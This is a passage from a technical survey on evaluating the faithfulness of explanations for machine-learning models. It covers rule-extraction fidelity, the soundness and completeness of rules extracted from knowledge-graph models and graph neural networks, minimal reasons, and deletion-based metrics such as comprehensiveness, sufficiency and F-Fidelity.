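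Fidelity also depends on the inputs used for extraction. When TREPAN generates examples, it draws the values of different features largely independently, so it can produce combinations that real data rarely contain. On Craven's telephone data, whose features were known to depend on one another, TREPAN's test-set fidelity was 89.3% with generated examples and over 95% with only the training data. On several other data sets, however, leaving out the generated examples lowered fidelity.

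Fidelity also gives every disagreement the same weight, which can make rules look worse than they are. In the lift experiment, most disagreements came when the network rated stopping and continuing about equally. Craven found something similar with a network that predicted the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. The tree's fidelity was only about 80%, but trading on its predictions would have produced nearly the same profits and losses over time as trading on the network's. He explained that many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny difference turns "up" into "down". Reporting fidelity separately for confident and borderline answers would distinguish these disagreements from more serious ones.

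### The same answers from different features

An extracted rule can match a model's answers without capturing the model's reasons. Suppose a loan network refuses everyone from a certain district and approves everyone else, but the extracted rule is to refuse everyone with a low income. Among 1,000 applicants, 100 live in the district, 100 have a low income, and 80 belong to both groups. The rule and the network disagree on the 20 applicants who live in the district but earn more and the 20 who earn little but live elsewhere. They agree on the other 960, so fidelity is 96%.

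Balanced fidelity is 89% and kappa is 0.78, so correcting for the common answer doesn't reveal that the explanation is wrong. An applicant from the district who finds a better-paid job will be refused again, and an auditor who reads the rule won't learn that the network discriminates by address.

To catch such cases, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) recommends also measuring *internal fidelity* (agreement on the decision process). A typical method applies a feature-importance technique such as SHAP to both models and measures how much their most important features overlap. Another compares counterfactuals, the changes to an input that would change each model's answer. In the loan example, moving to another district would change the network's answer, while a higher income would change the rule's.

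*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* describes a third option, ranking all the features by importance for each model and comparing the rankings with a measure such as Kendall's τ. This measure counts the pairs of features that appear in the same order in both rankings, subtracts the pairs that appear in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. If the network's ranking is district, income, debts, age and the surrogate's is income, district, debts, age, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Swapping debts and age instead would give the same score, although a mistake about the most important feature is more serious. Comparing only which features are in the top two would give a perfect overlap in either case, because both lists would contain district and income.

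A more serious weakness is that the comparison depends on the importance scores. *A Unified Approach* notes that these can be misleading and biased when features are correlated, which is when internal fidelity is needed. If district and income nearly always go together, an importance method may divide the credit between them for both models and make two different decision processes look alike. High internal fidelity then shows that two after-the-fact explanations match, but either could be wrong. Testing the models on applicants whose income and district don't go together is more direct, provided the network's answers to such unusual cases are meaningful.

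For models made of many decision trees, *A Unified Approach* compares structure directly instead of using importance scores. One measure is the share of trees that have at least one complete path in the extracted list, and another is the share that have at least one test in it. The second is lenient, since a tree counts even if a rule shares one test with it and then tests a feature the tree never uses. Neither measure works for a neural network, which has no paths to compare.

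### Rounding soft weights

As with the flu model, rules read off the weights of a differentiable rule learner can behave differently from the learner itself. This difference may barely lower the fidelity score.

A model that flags suspicious payments might add 0.6 if the sum is large, 0.3 if the hour is unusual and 0.3 if the recipient is new, and flag the payment if the total is above 0.5. Keeping only the weights above 0.5 leaves the rule "flag the payment if the sum is large". This rule disagrees with the model on one of the eight possible combinations, a small payment to a new recipient at an unusual hour, which the model flags because 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If that combination makes up 5 out of 1,000 test payments, fidelity is 99.5%, even though the rule leaves out one of the two ways a payment can be flagged.

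Rounding the concept values causes a similar problem even when the rule is exact. Suppose the perception network in the stopping car gives the red light and the pedestrian a probability of 0.4 each. The probability that at least one is present is 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the car stops. A display that rounds each concept to yes or no shows no red light and no pedestrian, and applying the car's own rule to that display gives "go".

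Rule extraction has long had this issue. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) write in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* that methods that extract rules neuron by neuron assume each neuron's output takes discrete values after training. Lal and Mithal note that some earlier methods replaced a neuron's smooth output with a hard 0 or 1. NN2Rules does not need this step for neurons with straight-line outputs, which is how it reaches 100% fidelity.

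A fidelity test for rounded rules should compare the final rules, exactly as the user sees them, with the original model and its soft weights. Comparing them with a rounded copy of the model would hide the rounding error. Even the right comparison can miss errors on combinations of conditions that are absent from the test set. With three conditions, a person can check all eight combinations by hand, but for larger models, ruling out such errors requires a proof that covers every input.

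## Soundness and completeness of extracted rules

Proving that extracted rules match a model on every input requires showing that the rules are both sound and complete. They are sound if the model gives every answer they derive, and complete if they derive every answer the model gives. Researchers have studied both properties mainly in models that predict missing facts in knowledge graphs.

### Facts, rules and the two guarantees

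A knowledge graph is a collection of facts about named things, such as "Alice has been in contact with Bob" or "Bob has flu". In the graph, people and diseases are points, and each fact is a labelled arrow between two of them. Most knowledge graphs lack many true facts, and predicting the missing ones is a common machine learning task. A model for this task takes one set of facts, called a dataset, and returns another.

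A rule also turns facts into facts. Take the rule "x has y if x has been in contact with some z, and z has y". It derives a new fact whenever someone can replace x, y and z with names so that every condition is in the dataset. The standard language for such rules is Datalog. If R(D) stands for the facts that a rule set R derives from a dataset D, and M(D) for the facts that a model M predicts from it, then

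- R is *sound* for M if R(D) ⊆ M(D) for every dataset D;
- R is *complete* for M if M(D) ⊆ R(D) for every dataset D.

Wang and colleagues illustrate unsound and incomplete rules with a patient, Alice, who has a fever. Fever can indicate flu or tuberculosis, and Alice has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model diagnoses only flu. The rule "x has y if x has a symptom that indicates y" also derives tuberculosis, so it is unsound. A rule set that derives no diagnosis for Alice is incomplete, because it leaves the model's prediction unexplained. A rule that requires both the symptom and contact with someone who has the same disease matches the model here, but to be sound and complete it would have to match the model on every other dataset too.

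Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An empty rule set is sound for every model, and a rule set that derives every possible fact is complete for every model. Together, the two properties rule out errors that a test sample can miss. In the earlier loan example, a rule about income agreed with the network on 96% of applicants, although the network's decisions were based on district. That rule fails any soundness check that includes a low-income applicant from outside the district.

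### Why no cut-off works for the flu model

The toy flu model described earlier adds 1 for each sick contact and predicts flu only if the total exceeds 1.5. Rule extraction with any cut-off below 1 produces the unsound rule "Alice has flu if one of her contacts has flu". On a test sample in which nobody has exactly one sick contact, that rule would still have a fidelity of 100%. Extraction with a cut-off of 1.5, the model's own threshold, produces no rules. The empty list is sound but explains none of the model's flu diagnoses.

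The mismatch arises because the model counts matches. DRUM, the rule learner behind this example, stores each relation as a table of zeros and ones and multiplies the tables. If Alice's contacts Bob and Carol both have flu, the result is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2, and if only Bob has flu, it is 1. An ordinary rule treats the two cases alike because it checks only whether there is a match.

A better extraction method would not help. Tena Cucala and colleagues proved that for some models built with Neural-LP, a related rule learner, no Datalog rules at all are both sound and complete. Wang and colleagues proved the same for DRUM. Applied to the flu model, the argument goes like this:

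1. Suppose some rule set is sound and complete for the model. Alice has been in contact with Bob and Carol, who both have flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu, so the rules must derive it.
2. Replace Carol's name with Bob's throughout the dataset. Alice now has one sick contact.
3. Datalog rules cannot require two variables to stand for different people. Unless the rules mention Carol by name, any derivation that used Bob and Carol still works with Bob in both places, so the rules still derive flu.
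4. The model does not predict flu from one sick contact. The rules are therefore unsound, which contradicts the assumption.

Letting rules state that two things are different solves this problem. For the toy model, an algorithm by Wang and colleagues produces the rule "x has y if x has been in contact with z₁ and z₂, both have y, and z₁ and z₂ are different". This rule is both sound and complete.

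Such rules quickly become unwieldy. If each contact had a weight of 0.01 and the threshold were 0.5, the rule would have to list 51 contacts and include 1,275 conditions stating that no two are the same. A model can also reach its threshold by adding up matches of several rules, so the algorithm has to check every combination. Wang and colleagues say that this search may be too slow in practice and that rules with so many conditions can be hard to interpret.

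### How much the printed rules leave out

The rules extracted from Neural-LP and DRUM are always sound if the cut-off equals the model's own threshold. Tena Cucala and colleagues tested how complete these rules were on twelve benchmarks from three public knowledge graphs. They hid a quarter of the training facts and trained Neural-LP to restore them. They then applied the model and its extracted rules to the same incomplete test graph, and divided the number of facts the rules derived by the number the model predicted.

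The rules often derived less than 3% of the model's predictions on the benchmarks from the graphs FB15K-237 and NELL-995, and typically between 5% and 30% on those from the third graph, WN18RR. In a similar test on DRUM, Wang and colleagues found that the rules covered less than 7%.

Tena Cucala and colleagues explain that so few rules passed the threshold because a rule's score was a product of seven weights, most of them below 0.5. Since 0.5⁷ is about 0.008 and the threshold was 0.01 or more, hardly any single rule could justify a prediction. Most predictions must have come from adding up many small contributions, which the printed rules do not show.

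Ordinary fidelity can be high even when the extracted rules miss most of the model's predictions. A graph with 1,000 entities and 10 relations has 10 million possible facts. Suppose a model predicts 10,000 of them and its rules derive 300 of those and no others. The rules miss 97% of the predictions, but they agree with the model on 99.9% of all possible facts because both leave out nearly all of them.

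### Taking the maximum instead of the sum

Tena Cucala and colleagues solved the problem by replacing the sums in Neural-LP with maximums, so a second match adds nothing. In the flu example, one sick contact gives 1 and two give max(1, 1) = 1. The model's output is now the score of the highest-scoring rule that matches the data, so it exceeds the threshold exactly when a rule scoring above the threshold matches. Those are the rules that the standard method prints, so the printed rules are sound and complete, although the new model can no longer represent "at least two sick contacts".

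Tena Cucala and colleagues judged that the new model performed about as well as the original across the twelve benchmarks. Wang and colleagues got less even results when they compared DRUM with a version that uses only maxima. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true facts that the model finds. The two versions scored within two points of each other on all the FB15K-237 benchmarks and three of the four from NELL-995. The new version scored 6 to 14 points lower than DRUM on WN18RR, and 31.9 against 85.4 on the remaining NELL-995 benchmark. It scored higher than DRUM on a small dataset of family relations, with 93.1 against 89.4.

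Some of the loss may come from rules the simpler model cannot represent, such as "x is a citizen of y if x was born in y and lives in y", which needs two separate links between the same person and country. Wang and colleagues also tried an intermediate version that can represent such rules. It scored 81.4 on the benchmark where the simpler model scored 31.9, but extracting a complete rule set from it can take exponential time.

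### Accurate networks with no sound rules

Neural-LP and DRUM had some sound rules, but Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, found none in R-GCN, a popular model for knowledge graphs. R-GCN is a graph neural network, which gives each point in the graph a list of numbers and repeatedly updates them using the numbers of the point's neighbours. In the version they studied, the network multiplies the neighbours' numbers by weights and adds them up.

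Training can make some of these weights negative, and then a new fact can cancel a prediction. This can't happen with Datalog rules, because adding facts to a dataset never undoes a derivation. Suppose a network adds 2 for each sick contact, subtracts 0.1 for each vaccinated contact, and predicts flu if the total is at least 1. The rule "one sick contact means flu" holds with up to 10 vaccinated contacts but fails with 11. Requiring two sick contacts raises the limit to 30. A rule with more conditions will still fail if there are enough vaccinated contacts.

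Morris and colleagues devised a test for outputs that extra facts can push down without limit in this way, and proved that no rule with such an output as its conclusion is sound. They then trained R-GCN on data that should have made rules easy to learn, namely existing knowledge graphs to which they had added the consequences of simple rules of their own, such as "if x is related to y by R, then also by S". R-GCN reached an accuracy of 99.66% on one of these datasets, but the test showed that every output of every R-GCN trained in the standard way could be pushed down without limit. No Datalog rule was therefore sound for any of these models, including the rules used to generate the data.

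One remedy is to set negative weights to zero during training. This makes the model *monotonic*, meaning that new facts can never remove a prediction. A few runs of the model can then show whether a rule is sound on every dataset. One runs the model on a tiny dataset containing only the facts that the rule requires. If the model predicts the rule's conclusion, it will also do so on any larger dataset that contains those facts. For a rule with several variables, one also has to test the cases in which two variables stand for the same thing.

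On the dataset where R-GCN had scored 99.66%, the monotonic model scored 99.67%, and 98% of the planted rules were sound for it. The monotonic model was also at least as accurate as R-GCN on four of the other five datasets with simple planted rules.

It did much worse when some planted rules contained a "not", as in "x is related to y by T if x is related to y by R and y is *not* related to anything by S". A monotonic model cannot represent these. Morris and colleagues therefore also tried a compromise, which sets small weights to zero until a chosen share of the outputs is monotonic. These are the results for one of the mixed datasets:

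| Required share of monotonic outputs | Accuracy | Planted rules without "not" that are sound |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement (standard R-GCN) | 89.0% | 0% |
| More than 0% | 79.5% | 0% |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% |
| All (no negative weights) | 66.9% | 52% |

The first step lowered accuracy by nearly 10 points and made none of the planted rules sound. Even the fully monotonic model missed almost half of them.

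### Scoring functions and averages

The method that Morris and colleagues used to turn the network's output into links could connect only things that already appeared together in some fact. Many systems instead use a scoring function, which rates any pair of things from their lists of numbers. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (Morris, Tena Cucala and Cuenca Grau, 2025) extends the work to these systems and shows that many of these functions become monotonic if their weights cannot be negative. Functions based on distance cannot be made monotonic in this way, because they subtract one thing's numbers from the other's. In the experiments, making the whole system monotonic either lowered performance slightly or raised it, and the researchers could extract many sound rules.

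Networks that average over neighbours are harder to explain. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, point out that averaging is often the default in practice. Even without negative weights, a new fact can lower an average and so remove a prediction. Some of these networks predict a property exactly when at least half of a node's neighbours have it. First-order logic, a much richer language than Datalog, cannot express "at least half", so no set of first-order rules can be both sound and complete for such a network.

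Morris and Horrocks also worked out which monotonic rules can be sound for averaging networks without negative weights, within a broad class of such rules. Suppose "Alice has flu if one of her contacts has flu" is sound, and Alice has one sick contact and 999 about whom nothing is known. The rule still applies, so the network must predict flu, although the average over her contacts is only 0.001. With more such contacts, the calculation gets arbitrarily close to the one for a person with no sick contacts. The network must therefore predict flu for that person too, so "Alice has flu if she has been in contact with anyone" is also sound.

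Any sound rule of this class can be replaced by simpler sound rules that check only what is known about Alice and whether she has any contacts, not who they are. Morris and Horrocks found that their trained networks did well on test data but had some nonsensical sound rules. Such a rule is still a good explanation, because the user learns something true and worrying about the network from it. For individual predictions, Morris and Horrocks provide a richer class of rules that always contains a sound explanation.

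### Minimal reasons for a single answer

A user may only want to know why the model gave one particular answer. The local counterpart of a sound rule is a *minimal reason*, also called an abductive explanation. It is a set of input features that fixes the answer whatever happens to the rest of the input, and from which nothing can be dropped. If the model κ gives the answer c to an input v, a set X of features is a reason if

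for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

and it is minimal if no smaller set contained in X also has this property. In the stopping car, if the display shows a red light and no pedestrian, the minimal reason for stopping is the red light. To explain why the car goes, one needs both the absence of a red light and the absence of a pedestrian.

Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, applied the idea to hybrid models in two stages. They first find a minimal set of concepts that fixes the reasoner's answer, and then, for each of those concepts, a minimal set of pixels that fixes how the perception network reads it. In one of their examples, the model decides whether the handwritten binary number 000 is greater than 101. The answer is no, and the minimal reason is just the two leading digits, because a three-digit binary number starting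 with 0 is at most 3 and one starting with 1 is at least 4. The second stage can therefore skip the other four images and look only for the pixels that make the network read the leading digits as 0 and 1.

Splitting the work this way made it feasible. For the binary digits, the perception network had only two hidden layers of ten units, and a neural network verifier could prove that no change to the remaining pixels would alter the reading. Across tasks that also included matching patterns in strings of digits and finding shortest paths in a Pacman-like grid, the average time per explanation ranged from under a minute to about eight minutes. The reasons contained about 16% of the input pixels on average. Purely neural models with similar accuracy were too large for the verifier to handle in reasonable time.

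The guarantee is strong, but more than one explanation can satisfy it. If the car sees both a red light and a pedestrian, each is a minimal reason for stopping. A display that shows only the red light may lead a passenger to think that the car would have gone if the light had been green. With pixels there can be a great many minimal reasons, and the one the program finds depends on the order in which it tries to discard pixels. Paul and colleagues discard dark pixels and those near the edges first, which they say makes the explanations look better. An explanation therefore resembles a handwritten digit partly because of the search order, and another order could give a stranger-looking set of pixels with the same guarantee.

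### Inputs that never occur

One objection to all these guarantees is that they cover inputs that will never occur in practice. A minimal reason must hold whatever values the other pixels take, including patterns that no pen could produce. The proof against R-GCN adds invented neighbours until they cancel the prediction. A network could follow a rule on every realistic graph and still fail this test, and R-GCN's accuracy of 99.66% suggests that it came close to following such a rule on its own kind of data. Morris and colleagues list looser definitions of soundness as future work.

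The objection is much weaker against the results on Neural-LP and DRUM, because having one sick contact is ordinary and the researchers measured the missing predictions on benchmark data. The purpose of the rules also matters, since Wang and colleagues have in mind safety-critical uses and legal duties to explain decisions, where someone may rely on a rule in a case absent from the test data.

A guarantee can also cover a narrower set of inputs. Paul and colleagues tried reasons that hold only for images within a chosen distance of the original. In the Pacman task, this reduced the average reason from 16% of the pixels to 10%. The smaller reason is easier to read, but it may leave out a pixel that would matter if it changed more.

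Wang and colleagues' second algorithm for DRUM extracts rules using one chosen dataset. For each prediction, it collects the chains of facts that contributed to it and turns them into a rule. The rules are sound on every dataset, and they derive all of the model's predictions on the chosen one. Extraction took less than three minutes on every benchmark. If the dataset changes, the rules remain sound but may not cover some new predictions, so the method suits data that rarely changes. Because the algorithm writes a rule for each prediction, the result can also be closer to a record of individual cases than a general account of the model.

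### The difficulty of checking

The other main objection is that extracted rules are computationally hard to verify. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking whether a given rule holds for a neural network on every input is co-NP-complete. The result covers networks with piecewise-linear activations, like those NN2Rules handles, and networks that compute only with zeros and ones. It holds both for simple rules about ranges of values and for the "m-of-n" conditions that TREPAN uses. A single counterexample disproves a rule, but every known method guaranteed to find one or rule it out takes time exponential in the network's size in the worst case.

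Wurm's proof turns a logic puzzle, a list of conditions on true-or-false variables, into a network whose output can reach 1 if and only if some setting of the variables meets all the conditions. The rule "for inputs between 0 and 1, the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A fast method for checking rules could therefore also solve such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible.

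For a whole rule set, one can also ask whether the rules contradict one another and whether they determine an output for every input. Wurm showed that both questions are at least as hard to answer as whether a single rule holds.

These results describe the worst case, which designers can often avoid. Paul and colleagues kept their networks small enough to verify. Morris and colleagues made theirs monotonic, so a few runs are enough to determine whether a short rule is sound. Extracting the complete rule set from the fully maximum-based version of DRUM takes under three minutes.

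Finding the rules can still take a lot of computation. Morris and colleagues checked only rules with one or two conditions, and only one-condition rules on benchmarks with many relations, because the number of candidates grows quickly. They found 13,640 sound rules for one monotonic model. Each of those rules holds on every dataset, but the total does not measure how many of the model's predictions the rules explain.

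## Deletion and intervention tests

Proving that rules are sound and complete requires a small or specially designed model. An easier check is to change something that the explanation names and see whether the answer changes. If a self-driving car stopped because of a red light, it should be less likely to stop when the light is removed from the image. Deletion tests remove parts of the input. Intervention tests overwrite values inside the model, such as the value it assigns to a concept.

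These tests can distinguish a cause of the network's output from something only correlated with it, which counting matching answers cannot do. In the earlier loan example, raising an applicant's income and running the network again would show that income made no difference, even though the rule about income had high fidelity.

### Removing the evidence or keeping nothing else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, put together seven collections of text in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They also defined two scores for the evidence that an explanation names. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its answer on the full input x. Let r be the named evidence, and x∖r the input without it. Then

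comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

where all the probabilities are for the model's original answer. Suppose a model gives a film review a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and the explanation highlights one phrase. Without the phrase, the probability falls to 0.30. With only the phrase, it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, so the phrase mattered a great deal. Sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the phrase was nearly enough by itself.

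A good explanation has high comprehensiveness but *low* sufficiency. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) reverses the sign of sufficiency so that higher is better, which would make it −0.05 here. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model is more confident without the evidence, which is odd if the evidence was the reason for its answer.

Many explanation methods score every word instead of picking out a phrase. To test these, DeYoung and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words, matching the average number that people had marked in that dataset. They also averaged results over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, and compared them with results for randomly ranked words. The comparison matters because removing any words may change the answer. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME's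 rankings scored 0.437 on comprehensiveness. Rankings from the model's attention weights scored 0.105, slightly above the 0.081 for random rankings. On sufficiency, where lower is better, attention scored 0.583 and random rankings scored 0.487.

### The same scores for graphs

Explanations of graph neural networks usually pick out part of the graph, such as a few bonds in a molecule. Researchers call the corresponding scores fidelity+ and fidelity−. Averaged over N graphs, with p for the probability of the answer in question, they are

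fidelity+ = (1/N) Σ [p(full graph) − p(graph without the explanation)]

fidelity− = (1/N) Σ [p(full graph) − p(explanation alone)]

For a single graph with the probabilities from the film review, fidelity+ is 0.60 and fidelity− is 0.05. According to *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022), a high fidelity+ indicates that the explanation is necessary, and a low fidelity− that it is sufficient. The survey also gives a combined score, which with equal weights is

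2 × fidelity+ × (1 − fidelity−) / (fidelity+ + 1 − fidelity−)

or about 0.74 in this case.

Some software counts changed answers instead of measuring changes in probability. The graph network library PyTorch Geometric does this in the "model" version of its function *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*. Fidelity+ is the share of graphs whose answer changes when the explanation is removed, and fidelity− is the share whose answer changes when only the explanation is left. With two possible answers, our example gets the best possible scores, a fidelity+ of 1 and a fidelity− of 0. If removing the evidence had lowered the probability only to 0.55, the answer would have stayed the same and fidelity+ would have been 0, even though the probability would have fallen by 0.35. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) calls the share of changed answers after removal the probability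 of necessity. Its probability of sufficiency is the share of graphs for which the explanation alone gives the original answer, which equals 1 minus this version of fidelity−.

The library also has a "phenomenon" version, which checks whether the deletion makes a correct prediction wrong or a wrong prediction correct. If a model wrongly classifies a molecule as type A, and then wrongly classifies it as type B after the deletion, only the "model" version records a change. The "model" version is better for measuring faithfulness because an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes.

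All these scores need a limit on the explanation's size. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that presenting the whole graph as the explanation gives the best possible scores, because keeping only the explanation leaves the input unchanged and removing it deletes the entire input.

### Two reasons to stop

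Logical rules can also make deletion tests misleading, because removing one concept may change nothing if another still satisfies the rule. Suppose the stopping car's rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the car is certain that both are present. Setting either concept to "no" leaves the other, so the car still stops. Each concept therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0, although each is a reason for stopping. The green light, which is not in the rule, also scores 0.

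Sufficiency does better here. The car stops when only the red light or only the pedestrian is left, so both get the best score of 0. The car goes when only the green light is left, so the green light gets the worst score of 1.

Conditions joined by "and" have the opposite result. If a bank's model flags a payment only when the sum is large and the recipient is new, deleting either condition removes the flag, so both have a comprehensiveness of 1. But neither condition is enough to raise the flag alone, so both have the worst possible sufficiency. If a model's reasoner combines conditions with "and" and "or", neither score is reliable by itself.

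The results also depend on what "deleting" a concept means. Suppose the car goes because there is no red light and no pedestrian. Setting these concepts to "no" changes nothing because they are already "no", so both appear irrelevant. Setting one of them to a probability of 0.5 instead would lower the probability of "go" from 1 to 0.5, and setting both to 0.5 would lower it to 0.25. A deletion score for concepts therefore means little unless the paper states the replacement value.

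### Deleting several things at once

Deleting the red light and the pedestrian together makes the car go, so the pair has a comprehensiveness of 1. Choosing which groups to test is difficult because there can be so many. The bird model's 112 attributes form 6,216 pairs and 227,920 groups of three. Explicit rules show which conditions can stand in for one another, but finding such groups in a learned classifier requires a search.

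*Infidelity* combines many deletions into one score. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for explanations that give each feature a number:

infidelity = E[ (I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Here f(x) is the model's output, Φ is the list of importance scores, and I is a random change subtracted from the input. The term I · Φ multiplies each feature's change by that feature's importance score and adds up the results, which gives the change in output that the explanation predicts. The rest of the formula subtracts the actual change, squares the difference and averages over the random changes. A lower score is better, and 0 means the explanation predicts every tested change exactly.

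In the car example, "yes" is 1 and "no" is 0, and the starting input has both a red light and a pedestrian. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, but deleting both changes it by 1. The table gives the infidelity of three explanations under two tests. The first test uses only the two single deletions, and the second also includes deleting both. Within each test, every deletion is equally likely.

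| Importance of red light and pedestrian | Single deletions only | Single and joint deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Suppose a rule joins two concepts with "or", and both are present. Deleting either one alone doesn't change the output, so if the test uses only single deletions, the best explanation is that neither concept matters. Adding the joint deletion corrects this, but no pair of importance scores then reduces infidelity to 0. The explanation has to predict the effect of the joint deletion by adding the two scores, and that sum can't match the joint effect if each score also matches the zero effect of its single deletion.

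Yeh and colleagues show that several popular explanation methods each minimise infidelity for some choice of deletions. One choice leads to Shapley values, the scores that SHAP estimates. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which the features could be added. The red light and the pedestrian each get 1/2, because whichever is added first makes the car stop and the other then has no effect. The two conditions for flagging a payment also get 1/2 each, because only the second one added triggers the flag. A reader therefore cannot tell from two equal scores whether removing one condition would change the answer.

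DFKI lists a related test, sensitivity-n, which deletes fixed-size groups of input features and correlates each group's total importance with the change in output. Correlation ignores scale, so doubling every importance score would not change the result, though it would usually change infidelity. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest deleting square patches, because deleting scattered pixels loses little information when the neighbouring pixels show much the same thing.

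Another approach is to search for the smallest sets of concepts that are enough to keep the answer, and for the smallest sets whose removal changes it. For the car, the first search gives {red light} and {pedestrian}, and the second gives {red light, pedestrian}. Either concept alone was enough to keep the answer, so both would have to be removed to change it. The results are reversed for the payment, where removing either concept changes the answer. The minimal reasons of Paul and colleagues, described earlier, are sets of the first kind that are proven to be sufficient. A search by deletion is weaker because it tries only the chosen replacement values, not every value the other features could take.

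### Inputs that the model never saw in training

The main objection to deletion tests is that the altered inputs are very different from the training data. MUTAG, a standard dataset, contains molecules labelled by whether they cause genetic mutations. Zheng and colleagues note that the accepted explanation for many of them is a nitro group, which has only two bonds. Calculating fidelity− means running the network, which was trained on whole molecules, on those two bonds alone. The network may then give a wrong answer even if its original answer was based on the nitro group. Similarly, removing the parts that an explanation marks as important can change the network's output just because the remaining input is unfamiliar, which gives a poor explanation a high fidelity+.

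In a hybrid model, the objection that deletion creates unfamiliar inputs applies mainly to the perception network. Blacking out a traffic light, for example, creates an image unlike any in its training data. Changing "red light" from "yes" to "no" is safer if the reasoner is a written rule, because the rule did not come from training data and applies to every combination of concepts. It is less safe if the reasoner is a small neural network.

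In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator deletes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far accuracy falls. The new model has learned from inputs with missing parts, so it should no longer make errors just because the gaps are unfamiliar.

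*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by Rong and colleagues that the shape of the deleted area can reveal the correct answer to a retrained network. Suppose an explanation method blacks out traffic lights high in the image when the car stops, and patches of road when it goes. The retrained network can learn that a black patch near the top means "stop". Its accuracy stays high, so the traffic light seems unimportant. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, because it requires training a new model for each explanation method being compared.

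Hsia and colleagues' more basic objection is that the retrained model is no longer the one that needed explaining. A network retrained on images without traffic lights might learn to rely on the brake lights of the vehicle ahead. If its accuracy held up, this would show that brake lights can predict the answer, but the original network may never have used them.

### Deleting less

Robust fidelity, the correction that Zheng and colleagues proposed for graphs, keeps the original model and makes smaller changes to the graph. One test deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁, rather than deleting the whole explanation. The other keeps the whole explanation, plus each edge outside it with probability α₂, rather than keeping the explanation alone. The evaluator repeats each test many times and averages the change in predicted probability. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the original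 scores. If α₁ is 0 and α₂ is 1, every graph stays intact and every explanation scores 0.

The experiments used α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.9 and 50 samples. On graphs with known explanations, the robust scores ranked better and worse explanations almost perfectly in seven of eight settings and in almost exactly the reverse order in the eighth.

Suppose that losing one or both bonds of a nitro group lowers the probability of "causes mutations" from 0.90 to 0.30. If each bond is deleted independently with probability α₁ = 0.1, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so the average drop is 0.19 × 0.60 ≈ 0.11. Deleting the whole group would produce a drop of 0.60. The robust score is therefore useful for comparing explanations, but it does not measure the size of the group's effect.

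Smaller deletions also make the problem with "or" worse. The same method, applied to the car's concepts when a red light and a pedestrian are both present, would delete both only 1% of the time. The correct explanation would score 0.01, whereas it would score 1 if both were deleted every time.

In *F-Fidelity*, the evaluator fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with up to a share β of their elements randomly removed, then removes at most that share during the test. For example, if β is 10% and an image has 10,000 pixels, the limit is 1,000 pixels. A test that would otherwise delete half of a 4,000-pixel explanation deletes a quarter of it instead. Because the removals in training are random, they carry no information from any explanation method, and the evaluator can use one fine-tuned copy to compare all the methods. In tests on images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered the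 known ranking of explanations better than earlier scores did.

The fine-tuned copy is closer to the original than a model retrained from scratch is, but it is still a different model. The two could reason differently even if they gave the same answers on ordinary inputs. The objection by Hsia and colleagues therefore still partly applies to F-Fidelity. Robust fidelity avoids the objection, but it relies on how the original model handles damaged inputs.

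### Better scores for the same explanations

Hsia and colleagues also showed that a developer can raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency without improving anything. They put a wrapper around a text classifier. A second network inside the wrapper recognises whether the input is a full text, only the highlighted words, or a text with the highlighted words missing. This is easy, because texts with missing words look different from normal ones. The wrapper then does one of three things:

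- For a full text, it returns the original model's answer.
- For the highlighted words alone, it returns the model's usual answer with a probability of 1.
- For a text without the highlighted words, it gives that answer a probability of 0.

In the film review example, this would raise comprehensiveness from 0.60 to 0.90 and improve sufficiency from 0.05 to −0.10. The table shows how comprehensiveness changed on a dataset of film reviews.

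| Explanation method | Original model | With the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Randomly chosen words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The model's performance on full reviews stayed the same, and so did the explanations. With the wrapper, randomly chosen words scored higher than any real explanation method did without it.

The trick works because each score depends heavily on altered inputs. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives m(r) − m(x∖r), or 0.85 − 0.30 = 0.55 for the film review. The probability on the full text cancels out, so this combined score depends only on the model's outputs for the two altered texts. Few developers would build such a wrapper, but even without one, two models could process real reviews in the same way and still get different scores because they react differently to incomplete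 reviews.

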